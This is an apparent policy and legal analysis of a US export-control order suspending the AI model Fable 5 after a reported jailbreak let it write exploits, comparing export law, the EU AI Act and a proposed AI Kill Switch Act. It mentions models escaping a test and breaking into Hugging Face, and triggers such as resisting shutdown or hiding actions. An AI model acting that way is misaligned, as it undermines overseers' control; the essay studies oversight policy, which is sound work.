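The June order sorted people by nationality because it relied on export law. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can use to tell a company that it now needs a licence. According to Rozenshtein, BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters take effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation.

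The letter cited two provisions. One, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* in title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement is close to a ban.

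Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but says that using the rule against every foreigner is unprecedented. Officials could reply that a narrower order would have been useless because Anthropic couldn't tell a Chinese intelligence officer from a Canadian programmer. But if that is true, the company also couldn't recognise an officer using an American's account.

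The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to the text on FindLaw, it covers technology that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. Kessler told Congress that the June order had not needed an interagency review, but that is hard to accept under this wording unless an earlier process had already identified such models.

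That process would also have made officials consider other models, because the statute requires them to take into account how the technology is developing abroad and how well a control would limit its spread. They would have had to ask what an order against Fable 5 could achieve while Kimi K2.7 was available to download.

Both provisions apply only if using Fable 5 over the internet counts as exporting it. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

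Commerce would probably defend itself by arguing that access exposes the technology itself. A Harvard Law Review essay suggests that officials could point to the risk that foreign laboratories will copy Fable 5 by distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations exclude that version from the rule on foreigners inside the United States.

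Rozenshtein suggests Commerce could instead argue that an answer is itself an export if it helps someone build a cyberweapon. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and such an answer might qualify. This is probably the better argument, but it makes the choice of Fable 5 harder to defend, because if GPT-5.5 writes the same exploit for a foreigner, that answer would be an export too.

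No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that the models count as "informational materials", a category that sanctions law protects. Section 4817 appears to support this argument, because it bars Commerce from using the section to control anything under the same protection.

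Legion dropped the case after Fable 5 returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She represents a client with a stake in the issue, but she is right that the next administration official who wants to use this power will face no ruling against it.

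### What a statute could add

The best argument for the June order is speed. Loveless explains it from an export lawyer's point of view in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. But that supports a short order with a prompt review, and export law set no deadline for the review.

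The European Union's AI Act provides more of a process. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, where necessary and appropriate. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The Commission must tell the developer the exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a response, though it can shorten this in an emergency. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

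Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the June order. Even with them, the Commission would have struggled to act on Amazon's finding alone. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and an exploit that Claude Haiku 4.5 can write is hardly specific to those capabilities. Evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were generally weak might have established such a risk.

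Congress has not created an equivalent power, but a bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, restrict or shut down a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them the year before.

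An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The bill mentions suspending individual accounts, disabling one capability, moving users to an earlier version of a model, and a full shutdown. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The developer would also have 60 days to go to a federal appeals court.

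That is a clearer path of appeal than Anthropic had, but the bill sets no date on which an order expires. It also would not have covered the June case, although Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that Lieu cited Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as evidence that the law had fallen behind. The incidents that trigger the power mostly involve a model acting on its own, such as by resisting a shutdown, hiding what it does, or causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage in a way its developer did not intend. They must also happen outside structured testing. In June, Amazon's researchers were testing the model, and nobody had lost control of it.

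Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) cites Adam Thierer of R Street, who thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop an attack. He also fears companies would treat the government's minimum as the target and stop competing on safety. His first objection seems stronger after June, but it applies at least as much to export law, which Commerce used without the limits the bill would impose.

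In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it by the end of the year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, focuses on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In its October letter to California's governor, Anthropic suggested letting officials ask a court to block a dangerous model. A judge would protect companies from arbitrary orders better than the Secretary who issued them, but would probably need technical advice and more time than a fast-moving attack allows.

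### Was Anthropic singled out?

GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout the suspension. R Street, a think tank, argues that if officials had a genuine national security concern, they would have applied the same controls to GPT-5.5. It also claims that Amazon's technique works on GPT-5.5, a stronger claim than Anthropic's finding that the model could produce the same results.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 seems to have faced a milder restriction. The law firm Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer, which had shown the government its next models, released them only to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. The developer expected a wider release within weeks. Mayer Brown does not name it, but the date fits GPT-5.6. No company besides Anthropic is publicly known to have received a compulsory order.

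Officials therefore applied some of their concern to another developer within two weeks, which weakens the claim that they only wanted to punish Anthropic. But that developer received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order after its own. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that may explain some of the difference. A company's refusal to cooperate can justify an order instead of a request, but it doesn't make the company's model more dangerous than a rival's.

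The government's best reply is that a regulator may act first where it has evidence. A food inspector who finds contamination in one factory can close it before inspecting the others. But she should then inspect them, especially if the first factory's owner says they use the same ingredients. Anthropic compared eight models before the controls ended, so officials also had time to test GPT-5.5. They had reason to test it because AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it in April.

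Acting only where evidence turns up also penalises the models that people test most. Suppose two models are equally flawed, and each week of testing has a 20% chance of exposing a serious flaw. If one gets ten weeks of testing and the other gets two, the chance of finding a serious flaw is 89% for the first and 36% for the second. A regulator that waits for reports would restrict the better-tested model more often, although it is no more dangerous. Running the same tests on every comparable model would correct this.

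Anthropic's history with the government raises the question of motive. Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. His reaction doesn't prove that Commerce acted because of that history, but without a published comparison of the models, officials have little evidence to rebut the suspicion that it did.

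Congress asked for that comparison during the suspension. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group in the House asked whether other companies should expect the same treatment. In August, senators were still asking the administration for its "public process and standards", according to a letter published by Schiff's office (2026). Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the abilities that worry it and publish a control on them that applies to every developer. The rule would then automatically cover a rival's equally capable model.

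### Who will report the next flaw?

Safeguards improve when people look for flaws and report them, and a suspension can discourage both. Suppose a developer saves $2 million by finding and fixing a flaw early. If every report carries a 3% chance of a suspension that costs $100 million, the expected loss is $3 million, and the developer does better financially by not looking. It could cut outside testing or make testers sign stricter secrecy agreements.

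So far Anthropic has done the opposite. It opened a programme for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, and promised to tell the government quickly about "significant" ones. But Anthropic decides which ones are significant, and the June order gave it a reason to define that term narrowly.

A law could require reporting. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report dangerous abilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Lieu's office, 2026). But developers can report only what they know, so such a duty does little to encourage them to look for flaws.

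The AI Kill Switch Act protects that search by excluding structured testing from the incidents that can trigger an emergency order. But the exclusion goes too far, because officials could not issue an order even if a test showed that anyone could get a model to attack a power grid. A better rule would protect a developer that reports a flaw promptly and repairs it, but allow a suspension if the flaw is severe and the repair fails.

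Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also develops competing models, called Nova. It stood to lose from the order as an investor, which makes its warning more believable, but it also stood to gain as a competitor. Officials can't weigh these motives precisely, but they don't need to, because anyone with access to Fable 5 could repeat the requests and check the responses.

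Companies like Amazon will often find flaws first because they have skilled researchers and early access. Ignoring their reports because they have a stake in the outcome would waste good evidence. Officials should respond to such a report by testing the model immediately, and should disclose the reporting company's interests when they act on it. In June, the government could have asked Amazon and Anthropic for the exact prompts and run them itself.

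### What a defensible order would state

The House members' letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Liccardo's office, put twelve questions to Lutnick. They asked whether the capability was unique to one model, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction and who would decide. An order that answered such questions when officials issued it would contain five things:

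- **The finding.** What the model did, how many attempts and manual steps it took, and whether anyone has misused it. Details that would help attackers can go in a classified annex, as the senators proposed for the administration's reply to them.
- **The baseline.** Which other models and tools officials compared it with, on what date, and whether those models had their safeguards on. If a model within the government's reach gives the same result, the order should say what officials will do about it.
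- **An independent check.** Testers who work for neither the accuser nor the developer should reproduce the result before the order, or within days of it in an emergency. They should also be independent of the department that issues it.
- **A time limit.** The order should lapse on a fixed date unless officials renew it with new evidence.
- **Conditions for return.** The developer should know which test the repaired model has to pass and who will run it. "Nobody can bypass the safeguards" is not a usable condition, because no developer can meet it.

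The developer should choose the milder responses, since it knows its own system and can change a classifier within days. It shouldn't make the final decision on a suspension that would cause it to lose a flagship product. An official who answers to Congress can make that decision for the first few days, and a court should review any extension using the independent testers' results.

For Fable 5, such an order might have lasted seven days. It could have required Anthropic to send all requests about code security to Opus 4.8, while leaving Fable 5 available for other requests and Mythos 5 unaffected. AISI could then have repeated Amazon's requests on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and tried harder tasks that only the strongest model could do. A week is realistic because AISI's jailbreak tests before the launch produced results within about three days. If all three models had written the exploit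 and Fable 5 had refused the harder tasks, the order would have lapsed. If Fable 5 had completed them, officials would have had the evidence for suspension that they never published in June.
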